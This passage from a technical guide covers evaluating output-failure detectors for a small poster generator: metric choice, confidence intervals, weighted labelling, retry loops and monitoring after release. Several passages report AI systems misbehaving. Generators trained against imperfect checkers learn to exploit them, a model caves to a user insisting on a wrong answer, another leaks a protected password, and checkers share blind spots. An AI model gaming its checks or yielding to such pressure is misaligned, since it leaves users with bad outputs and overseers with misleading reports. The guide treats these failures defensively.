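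AUPRC can be even less stable. A common way to calculate it is to average the precision at each failure's rank. If the four failures ranked 14th, 35th, 65th and 155th among 200 outputs, the AUROC would be 0.67 and the AUPRC 0.05, almost exactly the published values. Moving only the first failure from 14th to 1st would raise the AUROC to 0.69 and the AUPRC to 0.28.

#### The case for precision-recall curves

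*The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) argues for using precision-recall curves instead of ROC curves, which AUROC summarizes, when one class is rare. In one of the paper's simulations, a detector catches half of 1,000 failures at a false-alarm rate of 16%. About 75% of the outputs it flags are failures when there are 1,000 good outputs, but only about 25% are when there are 10,000. The ROC curve is the same in both cases.

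They found the same problem in real software that searches for microRNA genes. In a test where 0.8% of the candidates were real genes, the program with the highest AUROC, 0.886, had an AUPRC of only 0.054. Another program had a lower AUROC, 0.772, but a higher AUPRC, 0.106. A biologist with time to check only the top candidates would probably prefer the second program.

#### The case against AUPRC as a general rule

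McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, dispute the widespread belief that AUPRC is the better measure whenever one class is rare. They write the two areas in a form that makes them easy to compare:

AUROC = 1 − E[f(t)]

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − π) E[f(t)/q(t)]

In both formulas, t is the score of a randomly chosen failure, E is the average over failures, and f(t) is the false-alarm rate with the threshold at t. The second formula adds only the fixed failure rate and q(t), the share of all outputs that score above t. Dividing by q(t) makes false alarms count more near the top of the ranking, where q(t) is small.

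Moving any of the four failures above up a single place, past a good output, raises the AUROC by 0.0013. The AUPRC rises by 0.0014 if the failure was in 14th place, but by only 0.00004 if it was in 155th. McDermott and colleagues argue that the choice of metric should depend on which of these improvements matters, not on how rare failures are. They recommend AUPRC when false alarms do serious harm and people will act only on the highest scores. When missed failures do serious harm, they recommend AUROC, because the failures a detector is likely to miss have low scores.

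Under certain conditions, AUPRC provably favours improvements in groups where the rare class is more common. In a simulation where the rare class made up 5% of one group and 1% of another, selecting for AUPRC mostly helped the first group, and in one version it made the ranking within the second group worse. The effect was milder and less consistent on real data. For posters, the two groups could be those made from hard inputs and those made from easy ones. A developer who chooses a detector by AUPRC might get one that ranks posters from hard inputs well but is little help in finding the occasional failure on an easy one.

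McDermott and colleagues found 424 papers that repeat the general claim. Of these, 167 cite no source for it, and another 135 cite only works that don't make it. *VAE-Inf* (2026) still repeats the claim, citing Saito and Rehmsmeier.

Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024), in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, reply to Saito and Rehmsmeier more directly. In their simulations, AUROC stayed the same when the share of rare cases fell from 50% to 1%, while AUPRC changed drastically. Subtracting the AUPRC expected from guessing, or dividing by it, did not make results at different rates comparable, so "two and a half times as good as guessing" is only a rough description. Brabec, Komárek and colleagues add that the AUPRC ranking of two detectors can reverse when the failure rate changes.

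The two sides are mostly answering different questions. Saito and Rehmsmeier are right that an AUROC of 0.886 can mislead readers about how many flags will be correct. That is a reason to report precision at the expected failure rate, but it doesn't make AUPRC the best way to choose between detectors.

#### Recall at a fixed false-alarm rate

Saito and Rehmsmeier also simulated two detectors with the same AUROC. Detector A scores some failures above nearly all the good outputs and scatters the rest. Detector B gives most failures fairly high scores, but many good outputs score just as high. Their score distributions are simple enough to calculate the other measures exactly, here for a failure rate of 6%:

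| Measure | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| AUPRC | 0.45 | 0.16 |
| Recall at 1% false alarms | 32% | 4% |
| Recall at 5% false alarms | 47% | 19% |
| Recall at 40% false alarms | 80% | 87% |
| Delivered failure rate at 5% false alarms | 3.4% | 5.2% |
| Delivered failure rate at 40% false alarms | 2.1% | 1.4% |

Detector A is much better if a person has to check every flagged output. Detector B is better for a system that can tolerate rejecting 40% of its good outputs. AUROC doesn't reflect this difference at all, and AUPRC is always higher for A.

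Recall at a false-alarm rate chosen in advance is therefore the most useful single figure for comparing detectors. Unlike precision, it doesn't change with the failure rate, and it measures performance at a threshold someone might use. If the developer can give only a range of acceptable false-alarm rates, the area under that part of the ROC curve is a reasonable substitute. Richardson and colleagues separated two similar simulated detectors by measuring the area only up to a 10% false-alarm rate. Brabec and Machlica point out that in network security, where a false-alarm rate above 0.01% may be unacceptable, 99.99% of the full area is irrelevant.

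The delivered failure rate is closest to what users experience, but it should be reported with the false-alarm rate, since a detector can make it very low by rejecting almost everything. Summaries of the delivered failure rate across all thresholds can also mislead. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) examines one such summary, the area under the curve of delivered failure rate against the share of outputs accepted. In a test with 446 failures, a few ambiguous or wrongly labelled images to which the system had given its highest confidence scores raised the area so much that the worse of two methods appeared better.

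### How many test failures are enough

A detector that guesses can do well on a small test. Hermary, Mejri and Aouada (2026), in *An Insight on Evaluation Metrics Under the Imbalanced Case of Anomaly Detection*, scored random predictions 100 times at each of many class ratios. The AUROC averaged 0.5, but at the most extreme ratios the runs that beat 0.5 did so by about 0.25 on average, so a lucky run could easily reach 0.75. A test set with a single anomaly would give this spread, because the AUROC of random predictions would be equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The spread is therefore more likely to come from the small number of anomalies than from their small share of the test set.

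The same uncertainty affects recall, even after a perfect result. If a detector misses a share m of all failures, its chance of catching n independent failures in a row is (1 − m)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest miss rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence:

m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

Suppose a detector trained on other data catches all 21 of the 8-bit poster model's failures. It could still miss about 13% of failures in use. Ruling out a miss rate of 1% or more takes 299 failures without a miss:

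| Miss rate to rule out | Failures needed, with none missed | Random outputs to label at a 6% failure rate | At a 2% failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | about 480 | about 1,450 |
| 5% | 59 | about 980 | about 2,950 |
| 1% | 299 | about 5,000 | about 15,000 |

A good detector can easily fail such a test. One that misses only 1 failure in 200 has a 22% chance of catching 299 in a row. If the developer decides beforehand to allow one miss, showing that the miss rate is below 1% takes 473 failures.

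For the poster game, the first row is probably enough. If 6% of posters fail and the detector misses a tenth of them, about 0.6% of posters are undetected failures.

#### Intervals for small samples

The usual 95% confidence interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. If the detector catches every failure in the test set, the estimated standard error is zero, so the interval has no width. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) found that these intervals also contain the true value less often than they should in less extreme cases. In the paper's simulations with 100 test questions, 95% intervals contained the true value 92.5% of the time, and smaller tests had even lower coverage.

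For a single rate, they recommend the Wilson interval, which most statistics software includes:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

If the detector catches 17 of 21 failures, its recall is 81%, with a 95% Wilson interval of 60 to 92%. The familiar formula, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), gives 64 to 98%, and both limits are too high. Here p is the observed rate, n is the number of cases and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence.

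Measures that combine several counts, such as F1, need another method. Bowyer and colleagues use a Bayesian one. They add one to each of the four counts (failures caught, failures missed, false alarms and good outputs accepted), then use the totals as the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution and draw thousands of plausible sets of true rates from it. The developer calculates the measure for each set, and the middle 95% of the results is the interval. For the detector that accepted 12 failures and 893 good outputs, the delivered failure rate is 1.3%, with an interval of about 0.8 to 2.3%.

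Comparing two detectors on the same failures is hard because only the failures on which they disagree help to decide between them. If A catches three failures that B misses, and B catches none that A misses, a split at least that one-sided would occur by chance a quarter of the time. If all the disagreements favor the same detector, it takes six of them to bring the probability below 5%.

### Labelling fewer outputs

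With random sampling, most of the labels go to good outputs with low scores. The developer can use fewer labels by sampling high-scoring outputs more heavily and weighting each labelled output to correct for the imbalance. An output i selected with probability qᵢ represents 1/qᵢ outputs, so the estimated number of failures is the sum of 1/qᵢ over the failures found. Every output must have some chance of selection, because weighting can't correct for outputs that could never be sampled.

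Suppose the developer scores 10,000 posters and can label 400 of them:

| Group | Posters | Labelled | Failures found | Weight | Estimated failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 950 | 50 | 25 | 19 | 475 |
| Just below the threshold | 1,050 | 150 | 13 | 7 | 91 |
| Low scores | 8,000 | 200 | 1 | 40 | 40 |

The detector flagged 475 of an estimated 606 failures, so its recall is about 78%. The standard error is roughly 6.5 percentage points, compared with 8.4 for a random sample of 400. A random sample would need about 660 labels to be as precise.

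Much of the remaining uncertainty comes from the single miss in the last row. Without it, the estimated recall would be 84%, and with a second miss it would be 74%. A single miss changes the estimate more if the developer labels too few low-scoring posters. With only 20 labels in that group, each labeled poster would represent 400, and one miss would cut the estimated recall from 84% to 49%. One wrong label could change the estimate just as much, so a second person should check any failure with a large weight. Redwood's estimate of 2.2 failures per 100,000 snippets for its injury filter also relied on weights.

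In *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026) tested a refined version on six datasets. They divided the data into groups, sampled each group in proportion to its size and, within groups, favoured items whose scores suggested an error. They estimated a classifier's overall error rate, which is simpler than estimating recall. On a commercial dataset with an error rate of 0.44%, random sampling needed 4.5 to 6 times as many labels to estimate the rate as precisely.

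The method depends on how well the scores predict errors. On a small breast-cancer dataset, favouring suspicious items without first dividing the data into groups was slightly worse than random sampling, but with the groups it was 1.65 times as efficient. *Needle in a Haystack* (2020) describes another approach, which labels items in batches and updates the selection chances after each batch. In Marsigli and Lopez de Haro's tests, adaptive sampling of this kind did better than their own method on images of handwritten digits but had no consistent advantage on the breast-cancer data.

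### Several failures from one input

The formulas so far treat test failures as independent, but they are not independent if many come from the same input. A test set made from the 5,000 posters that Munk and colleagues generated from 50 inputs would contain hundreds of failures but far fewer independent ones.

Suppose a test has 60 failures from 12 inputs, and 30 of the failures come from one input. The detector catches 27 of those 30 and 15 of the other 30, for a recall of 70%. Treating the failures as independent gives a standard error of about 6 points, but without that one input, the recall would be 50%.

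To allow for this, the developer can calculate an interval by resampling whole inputs:

1. Draw 12 inputs at random from the 12 in the test, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Keep all the outputs from each selected input, and calculate the recall.
3. Repeat this 2,000 times.
4. Discard the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5% of the results. The rest span the interval.

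About 35% of the samples will leave out the dominant input and have a recall of around 50%, so the interval will be much wider than one based on the standard error of 6 points.

Resampling can't show the uncertainty in recall if the detector missed nothing, because every sample will also have a recall of 100% and the interval will have no width. Bowyer and colleagues found that in small tests, both ordinary resampling and a standard correction for clustered data gave intervals that were too narrow, while a Bayesian model with a separate success rate for each cluster did better. A simpler precaution after a perfect result is to count inputs instead of failures. If 299 failures came from only 30 inputs, using n = 30 in the formula raises the upper limit on the miss rate from 1% to 9.5%.

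The best remedy is to collect one output from each of many inputs.

### Checklist for a reported result

1. Count the failures in the test set. If the paper gives only the total and the failure rate, multiply them. With fewer than about 30 failures, even a perfect recall leaves room for a miss rate of 10%.
2. Find out which class the paper calls "positive". A high F1 for recognising good outputs may conceal a poor recall of failures.
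3. Compare accuracy, F1 and AUPRC with the scores of a detector that accepts everything, flags everything or guesses.
4. Recalculate precision for the failure rate of your own generator. If the paper doesn't give the recall and false-alarm rate at the same threshold, this may be impossible.
5. Look for recall at a false-alarm rate that your system could tolerate. Two detectors with the same AUROC may differ greatly there.
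6. Check whether the researchers chose the threshold, the model or the training method on the test data.
7. Check that all outputs from one input were on the same side of the split, and that any confidence interval allows for several failures from one input.
8. Find out where the failures came from. Damaged texts, another generator's mistakes or a hand-picked set of obvious cases may be easier to detect than the failures in your product.
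9. See who labelled the test set. If the same judge labelled the training data, the detector may get credit for repeating its mistakes.
10. If the researchers sampled some outputs more heavily than others, look for the weights and ask how much the result would change with one more miss in the group with the largest weight.

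## Setting the threshold, retrying and keeping the detector current

Once the detector has passed its tests, the developer has to choose the score above which it flags an output and what the system does with flagged outputs. Both choices depend on how much harm a missed failure does and how much time and compute another attempt takes. The developer also has to revisit them after release, because the generator, its inputs and its failures all change.

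### A threshold from the costs of mistakes

Suppose an output has a failure probability p. Accepting it costs p × C_miss on average, where C_miss is the harm done by a miss. Flagging it costs (1 − p) × C_alarm on average, where C_alarm is the cost of a false alarm. Flagging is cheaper when

p > C_alarm / (C_alarm + C_miss)

If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/21, or 4.8%. The 8-bit posters have an average risk of 6%, so the system should flag even an average one. This rule is a special case of one in Elkan (2001), *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, which is to choose the decision with the lowest expected loss. The threshold depends only on how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm, so the developer can ask how many good posters it would be worth discarding to stop one bad one.

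The formula requires probabilities that match real failure rates. If the detector was trained on equal numbers of failures and good outputs, correcting for the class ratio converts the 4.8% threshold to a raw score of 44%.

A developer who doesn't trust the probabilities can instead try many thresholds on held-out data and keep the one with the lowest total error, with mistakes weighted by how serious they are. The widely used Python library scikit-learn has a tool for this, and its example treats approving a bad loan as five times as costly as refusing a good one. This search is unreliable with only 21 failures, because one failure with an unusually low score can pull the threshold down a long way when each miss counts 20 times as much as a false alarm.

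The formula also assumes that flagging a real failure costs nothing. In a retry loop, every flag costs another attempt, and the replacement may be an undetected failure too. Let c be the cost of one attempt, as a share of the cost of a miss, and let V be the expected cost of starting again. The system should accept an output if p is below V, which gives

V = c + E[min(p, V)]

If c is 5%, the detector from the earlier examples (recall 80%, false-alarm rate 5%) has a V of 6.9% at a 6% failure rate. The replacement takes 1.1 attempts on average, which adds 5.5% to V, and its 1.3% chance of being a failure adds the rest. *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (2025) treats repeated generation as the same kind of problem, known as Pandora's box, in which someone pays to open boxes and decides when to stop and keep the best prize found so far.

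### A limit on delivered failures

Some developers will find it easier to set a limit, such as no more than 5% of accepted posters being failures. They could choose the most lenient threshold that meets the limit on held-out data, but a threshold chosen this way meets it partly by luck.

*Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models* (Rafe and Das, 2026) reports tests of decision gates, where a program acts on a model's answer only if the model's confidence is above a threshold. One model, Jev, sorted requests to a virtual assistant into 150 categories. With a threshold set on held-out data to target a 5% error rate, it answered 93% of the requests and got 4.9% of those wrong, but the upper confidence limit on its error rate was 6.6%. On decisions from business workflows, it answered only 17% and got 5.8% of those wrong.

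Rafe and Das also tried a stricter method called Learn-then-Test:

1. Fix 50 candidate thresholds before looking at any data.
2. For each one, count the errors among the accepted calibration decisions, and test whether the results rule out an error rate above 5%.
3. Make each test 50 times stricter to allow for the number of tests.
4. Use the most lenient threshold that passes.

The error rate then stays within 5% with at least 90% confidence, provided new requests resemble the calibration data. With this guarantee, Jev answered only 52.8% of the assistant requests, with 0.9% errors, and only 8.3% of the workflow decisions. For most of the other models, no threshold gave this guarantee on the workflow decisions.

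A poster developer can lose less by choosing one threshold in advance and testing only that one on fresh posters. If people label 105 random accepted posters, each from a different input, and find at most two failures, the developer can be 90% confident that fewer than 5% of delivered posters are failures. A detector whose true failure rate among accepted posters is 1.3% would pass this test 84% of the time. Showing that the rate is below 2%, with about the same chance of passing, would take roughly 1,700 accepted posters.

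### What a retry loop delivers

On each attempt, the loop accepts a good output with probability (1 − π)(1 − f), accepts a failure with probability π(1 − r), or flags the output and tries again. The chance that an attempt ends the loop is therefore

a = (1 − π)(1 − f) + π(1 − r)

The loop delivers a failure on attempt t if it flagged the first t − 1 outputs and then missed one, which has probability (1 − a)^(t−1) × π(1 − r). Adding this up over all attempts gives

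delivered failure rate = π(1 − r)/a, and expected attempts = 1/a

With r = 0.8, f = 0.05 and a failure rate of 6%, a is 0.905. The loop takes 1.1 attempts on average, and 1.3% of the outputs it delivers are failures. For an input that fails 80% of the time, a is 0.35, so the loop takes 2.9 attempts on average and 46% of the outputs it delivers are failures.

A retry limit doesn't change the failure rate among delivered outputs for a given input. Stopping after R attempts multiplies both the chance of delivering a failure and the chance of delivering anything by 1 − (1 − a)^R, where a is the chance that an attempt is accepted. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) derives this result for reasoning steps that a model repeats until they pass a check.

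*Odds Law* (2026) writes the effect of a check in terms of odds, which makes the role of the detector clearer. In the terms used here,

odds of a delivered failure = [π/(1 − π)] × [(1 − r)/(1 − f)]

The second factor depends only on the detector, and here it is 0.21. When the detector accepts an output, the odds of failure fall to about a fifth of what they were, whatever the input. That reduction is enough when the odds start at 1 to 16, but not when they start at 4 to 1.

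### Hard inputs and the five-second budget

Munk and colleagues sampled 50 inputs repeatedly and calculated how many attempts the generator would need on average for each input before GPT-4o passed one. In their tests on a gaming PC with an RTX 3070 graphics card, loading the 8-bit version of the generator took about 1.4 seconds, and each attempt took about 1 second.

The table compares their figures, calculated as if GPT-4o were a perfect checker, with the results the example detector would give on the same inputs. The times don't include checking.

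| Input (8-bit version) | Pass rate | Attempts and time, perfect checker | Attempts and time, example detector | Failures delivered by the detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 93% | 1.07, 2.5 s | 1.11, 2.5 s | 1.5% |
| Harder than 75% of inputs | 77% | 1.30, 2.7 s | 1.29, 2.7 s | 5.9% |
| Harder than 95% | 39% | 2.54, 3.9 s | 2.02, 3.4 s | 24% |
| Hardest | 21% | 4.76, 6.1 s | 2.80, 4.2 s | 44% |

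The detector finishes sooner on the hardest inputs only because it accepts bad posters, so a short average wait doesn't mean a retry loop is working well.

Averages also don't show how often the loop runs out of time. The 8-bit version can load and make three attempts within five seconds. Even with a perfect checker, three attempts would produce no good poster about half the time for the hardest input, and 22% of the time for the input at the 95th percentile of difficulty.

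The 4-bit version can make five attempts in the same time, and Munk and colleagues found it slightly faster than the 8-bit version for most inputs. That comparison depends on the checker being perfect. With the example detector and a 22% failure rate, 5.6% of the outputs delivered by the 4-bit version would be failures, which is hardly better than the 8-bit version with no detector.

A stricter standard has a similar effect. Munk and colleagues estimate that the 8-bit version would need an average of 2.6 seconds to meet the moderate human standard and 3.6 seconds to meet the strict one, both within the budget. But if the detector's r and f stayed the same, 5% of the delivered outputs would fail the moderate standard and 20% would fail the strict one. The time estimates are probably a little low because they use the average pass rate, which ignores the extra attempts that hard inputs need.

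### Why more retries don't remedy misses

A retry loop stops when it accepts an output, so if it accepts a failure, no later attempt can correct the mistake. *Verification-Gated Redraw and Repair for Local Small Language Models* (2026) reports this problem for both regenerating and repairing failed outputs. The checks accepted some outputs that later failed the final tests, so neither method was triggered for them. The study found no false alarms, so more retries would have had nothing to fix.

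Retries can even raise the overall share of failures that users receive. Suppose 5% of inputs fail 80% of the time and the rest fail 2.1% of the time, which gives an average of 6%. Nearly all the easy inputs get an accepted poster on the first attempt, while the hard ones keep coming back:

| Retry limit | Requests left without a poster | Failures among all accepted posters | Failures among posters accepted on the last allowed attempt |
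|---|---|---|---|
| 1 attempt | 9.5% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| 2 attempts | 2.5% | 1.8% | 7.8% |
| 3 attempts | 1.4% | 2.1% | 30% |
| 5 attempts | 0.6% | 2.5% | 45% |
| No limit | 0% | 2.7% | – |

With the same detector, the delivered failure rate is twice as high with unlimited retries as with a single attempt. The formula still holds for each input, but applying it to the average failure rate gives 1.3%, which underestimates the rate for a system that must deliver something for every request.

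Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) found this pattern in real programs in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. They let language models rewrite programs until one passed a set of unit tests, then ran a longer set of tests to find accepted programs that were wrong. The share of accepted programs that were wrong rose with the number of attempts, because the models solved the easy tasks early.

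They then gave each correct program a value of 1 and subtracted a penalty for each wrong one. With a penalty of 4, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models, even though they subtracted nothing for computation. With a high enough penalty, the best choice was to make no attempts. The same reasoning applies to the input that fails 80% of the time. Since 46% of its accepted posters are failures, a retry loop does more harm than good if a bad poster hurts more than 1.2 times as much as a good one helps.

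The rise was much more gradual for some models, such as Code Llama, and Stroebl and colleagues could not explain the difference. The study covers only short programs, but the limit follows from the arithmetic, so it applies to any checker that misses some failures.

#### Failures that several judges miss

In the examples so far, every failure has the same 20% chance of getting past the detector. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) lets this chance vary between outputs. It may be close to 100% for mistakes that the generator tends to make and the detector tends to miss.

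Suppose an input fails 80% of the time, always in a way the detector can't recognise. The retry loop would then accept almost every first attempt, and 81% of the outputs it delivered would be failures. This is slightly more than with no detector, because the detector flags only good outputs. This can happen even if the detector's recall over all inputs is 80%.

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives evidence of such shared blind spots. Eight LLM judges checked Llama 3.1 70B's answers to the MATH-500 maths problems. A third of the 11,015 wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of the judges. Taking a majority vote over nine judge calls instead of using a single call raised acceptance of correct answers from 93.1% to 95.5%, but also raised acceptance of wrong ones from 50.7% to 53.4%.

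Extra calls help when they increase the acceptance rate for correct answers by a larger factor than the rate for wrong ones. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, nine calls made the judges accept fewer wrong answers and more correct ones. With 64 attempts per question, this raised the share of questions answered correctly by 4.8 percentage points. The developer can check whether extra calls will help by running the judges on a few labelled outputs.

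Iyengar also shows that a checker can do harm when the system can't retry. An AI agent fixed 32.5% of a set of software problems in one attempt. Filtering its work with an LLM checker reduced this to 25.1%, because the checker rejected some correct fixes.

#### Repeated checking

Watts and Sokol (2026) are more optimistic in *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*. In their method, repeated checking with regeneration, n LLM checkers vote on each output, and the system generates a new one unless at least k approve. If a single checker approves an output with probability q, the output passes with probability

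P(n, k) = Σ (n choose i) qⁱ(1 − q)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, for i from k to n

Let P_g and P_b be this probability for good and bad outputs, and let c be the cost of a check relative to a generation. Then

delivered failure rate = πP_b / [πP_b + (1 − π)P_g]

average cost = (1 + nc) / [πP_b + (1 − π)P_g]

They ran two experiments with six checkers, each on a single prompt chosen because it often made the model fail. In the first, GPT-4o-mini solved a maths problem and then faced a user who insisted on a wrong answer. It gave a wrong final answer 62% of the time without checking and 15.6% of the time with checking, at 6.6 times the cost. In the second, GPT-3.5 had to keep a password from a user. It revealed the password in 22% of the initial trials and in 3.2% of the accepted outputs.

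The second improvement is smaller than it looks, because the generator failed only about 15% of the time during that run. Of 1,137 outputs, 168 were real failures, and the system rejected 136 of them and accepted 32. The reported threshold also seems to be wrong. Watts and Sokol say they required four approvals out of six, but their formulas give the predictions they report, 15.5% and 2.2%, only if three approvals are required.

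They calculate that more checkers could reduce failures to one in a trillion at 109 to 160 times the cost of an unchecked output. This requires at least one good output to have a higher approval rate than every bad one. They tested this condition on 50 or 100 outputs per task, too few to reveal a rare failure that nearly every checker approves. They acknowledge that nobody can fully guarantee the condition.

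Running most small detectors again on the same text would not help, because they give it the same score every time. The developer would need several different detectors whose missed failures overlap as little as possible.

### Limits, later attempts and fallbacks

The time budget allows three attempts at each poster, but the earlier table suggests that the third needs closer scrutiny. In that example, an input that has produced two flagged posters has an 84% chance of being one of the hard ones. The developer can account for this by raising the assumed failure rate from 6% to 29% after the first flag and to 67% after the second, each time using the new rate to calculate the next poster's failure probability. This in effect makes the threshold stricter on later attempts.

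A stricter threshold is also the best use of any spare time the system has. Suppose the detector could reach 95% recall with a 40% false-alarm rate. At a 6% failure rate, 0.5% of the delivered texts would be failures instead of 1.3%, and the loop would average 1.8 attempts instead of 1.1. An 8-bit poster would take a little over three seconds on average. Stopping generation early when a partial text looks bad would save some of that time.

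Giving the generator feedback on what was wrong may improve the next attempt, but the formulas no longer apply because the attempts are not alike. *Valid Stopping in Adaptive Generator-Verifier Loops* (2026) warns that a generator that adapts to a checker's responses can produce outputs that exploit the checker's weaknesses. The paper proposes a stopping procedure that keeps the expected share of bad accepted outputs below a chosen limit even when the generator adapts in this way. Retries without feedback are simpler for a small generator like DefameLM, which learned to take only structured data as input.

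When the attempts run out, the game needs a fallback. Munk and colleagues suggest simplifying the input or generating posters in advance during loading screens, though they tested neither. Dropping one of two damaging facts would probably make the task easier. Generating in advance gives the system more time to meet a stricter threshold. A stock poster is the safest choice, although it can't mention what the player discovered. The system shouldn't deliver the least suspicious of the flagged posters, because after three flags on one input nearly all of them are likely to be failures.

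### What changes after release

The share of outputs the detector flags is easy to monitor because it requires no labels, but it can be misleading. The next table shows how four situations would look for first attempts with the example detector. In the last row, 3% of outputs have a new kind of failure that the detector flags no more often than good outputs.

| Situation | Outputs flagged | Delivered failure rate |
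|---|---|---|
| Normal | 9.5% | 1.3% |
| The generator's failure rate doubles | 14.0% | 2.8% |
| The detector's false-alarm rate doubles | 14.2% | 1.4% |
| A new kind of failure appears | 9.4% | 4.4% |

A rise in flags can mean that either the generator or the detector has become worse. Reading roughly 50 flagged outputs would usually show which, since about 69% of them would be real failures if the generator had become worse and about 34% if the detector had. The new kind of failure more than triples the failure rate among delivered outputs without visibly changing the flags.

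Only random audits of accepted outputs can reliably find such failures. Suppose people read 100 accepted posters a week and investigate if they find four or more failures. At the normal failure rate of 1.3%, this would cause a needless investigation about once in 22 weeks. Each weekly audit would have a 74% chance of detecting a rise to 5%, but only a 29% chance of detecting a rise to 2.7%, so smaller changes take several weeks of audits to establish. The audit must include posters with very low scores, because a new kind of failure may well be among them.

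This is harder for an offline game because the developer never sees the players' posters. The developer could ask players for permission to collect their inputs and posters, or regenerate posters from the inputs of test players. Player complaints are useful for finding new kinds of failure, but not for measuring how common those failures are.

#### New inputs and new generators

A detector that works well on familiar inputs can wrongly accept new ones. Rafe and Das found that Jev accepted 31% of requests outside its 150 categories, even at a threshold that kept errors on ordinary requests near 5%. Adding an "out of scope" option reduced that share to 19.5%. An expansion that adds factions and characters to the game would be the obvious time to retest, because DefameLM's posters get worse when the input contains unfamiliar names.

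A detector needs a new test when its generator is updated, even if the new version fails less often, because recall may fall as the generator improves. Iyengar found that the share of wrong programs that passed a fixed set of tests rose from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a weak model, to 31% for GPT-4o. Stroebl and colleagues found more errors among the accepted programs of weaker models. Both findings can be true because a weak model writes so many more wrong programs, even though each one is easier to catch.

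Adjusting the threshold may be enough to fix this. Iyengar compared a stronger and a weaker Llama model using 19 reward models. At a fixed threshold, the stronger model's wrong answers passed more often than the weaker model's with 16 of the 19. After Iyengar reset the threshold for each generator so that 90% of its correct answers passed, this happened with only 9. The developer should expect to retrain probes, however, because new weights can change what the generator's activations mean.

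A company that provides a closed model may also change it without notice. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes how to find "border inputs", for which the model gives each of two outputs about half the time. Sending these inputs regularly should reveal even a small change in the model, because it would shift that balance.

### Training the generator against its own detector

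A developer may want to use a working detector to improve the generator, for example by fine-tuning the generator on accepted posters. This removes the failures that the detector catches and keeps the ones it misses. In the running example, 12 of the 905 accepted posters are failures. If the detector missed them all for the same reason, the new generator might fail only 1.3% of the time, but the detector would catch almost none of its failures, so retrying would no longer help.

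Reinforcement learning, which rewards the generator for low failure scores, is riskier because it can teach the generator new ways to get bad posters accepted. For example, a poster that named every fact in a sentence that makes no sense would satisfy a coverage score. Stroebl and colleagues warn that models trained with imperfect checkers may learn to exploit the checkers' weaknesses instead of solving the task.

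It is safer to improve the generator with labels from people or from a judge that the runtime detector did not learn from. If the developer uses a detector for training, a different one should check the new generator's outputs. Either way, the old recall figure no longer applies, and people need to label fresh outputs from the new generator before its release.

### A release and retraining procedure

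*TRACER* (Rida, 2026) trains small classifiers to replace an LLM and automatically releases one only if it agrees with the LLM often enough on data not used for training or setting the threshold. Otherwise, the LLM keeps doing the work. On a task that the small classifiers could not learn, the system released none of them in any of the nine tests. But one classifier that passed a 95% requirement with 95.2% agreement reached only 93.0% on later test data. A narrow pass is therefore weak evidence that a classifier will meet the requirement on new data, especially if it was chosen as the best of several candidates.

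*A Classifier That Teaches Itself* (Răduță, Velicu and colleagues, 2026) describes a document classifier from the researchers' company, FlowX.AI. It retrains when it has enough new data, after a set time or when the inputs drift. A new version must do at least as well as the old one on the most important classes and on a frozen test set that never enters the training data. To test the rule about important classes, the researchers deliberately mislabelled 60% of the training documents in one class. The F1 for that class fell from 0.609 to 0.345, and the system blocked the release. This was an easy case, and they did not test the system on data that changed over time.

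Their classifier gets new labels by sending its least confident cases to an LLM judge. This collects borderline examples efficiently, but it would never correct the detector when it confidently misses a failure. If the test set contains few failures, a rule that rejects any new detector scoring below the current one would also block many equally good detectors by chance.

For the poster game, a workable procedure is:

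1. Record the exact versions of the generator, its settings, the detector and the threshold, and treat any change to one of them as a new release.
2. Run the complete loop on several hundred new inputs, including the retry limit and the fallback. Have people label the delivered posters, and report the delivered failure rate, the share of fallbacks and the slowest waiting times.
3. Release the system with a way to return to the previous version. Where players agree to share data, log each attempt's score and number.
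4. Audit random accepted posters on a schedule, and read some flagged ones when the share of flags changes.
5. Consider retraining when an audit finds too many failures, when the number of confirmed failures has grown by about half, or when the generator or the game's content changes. If only the failure rate has changed, try adjusting the threshold first.
6. Add some of the new failures and good posters to the training data, and reserve others for a recent test set, keeping each input on one side.
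7. Compare the old and new detectors at the same false-alarm rate on both the frozen and the recent test sets. Read every failure that only the old detector catches, and block the release if several are of the same kind.

Logs should also record checks that crashed or timed out. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends marking such a result as indeterminate and repeating the check on the same output. If the check flagged the output, the system must not keep repeating the check until the output passes, because more and more of the accepted outputs would have passed by luck.
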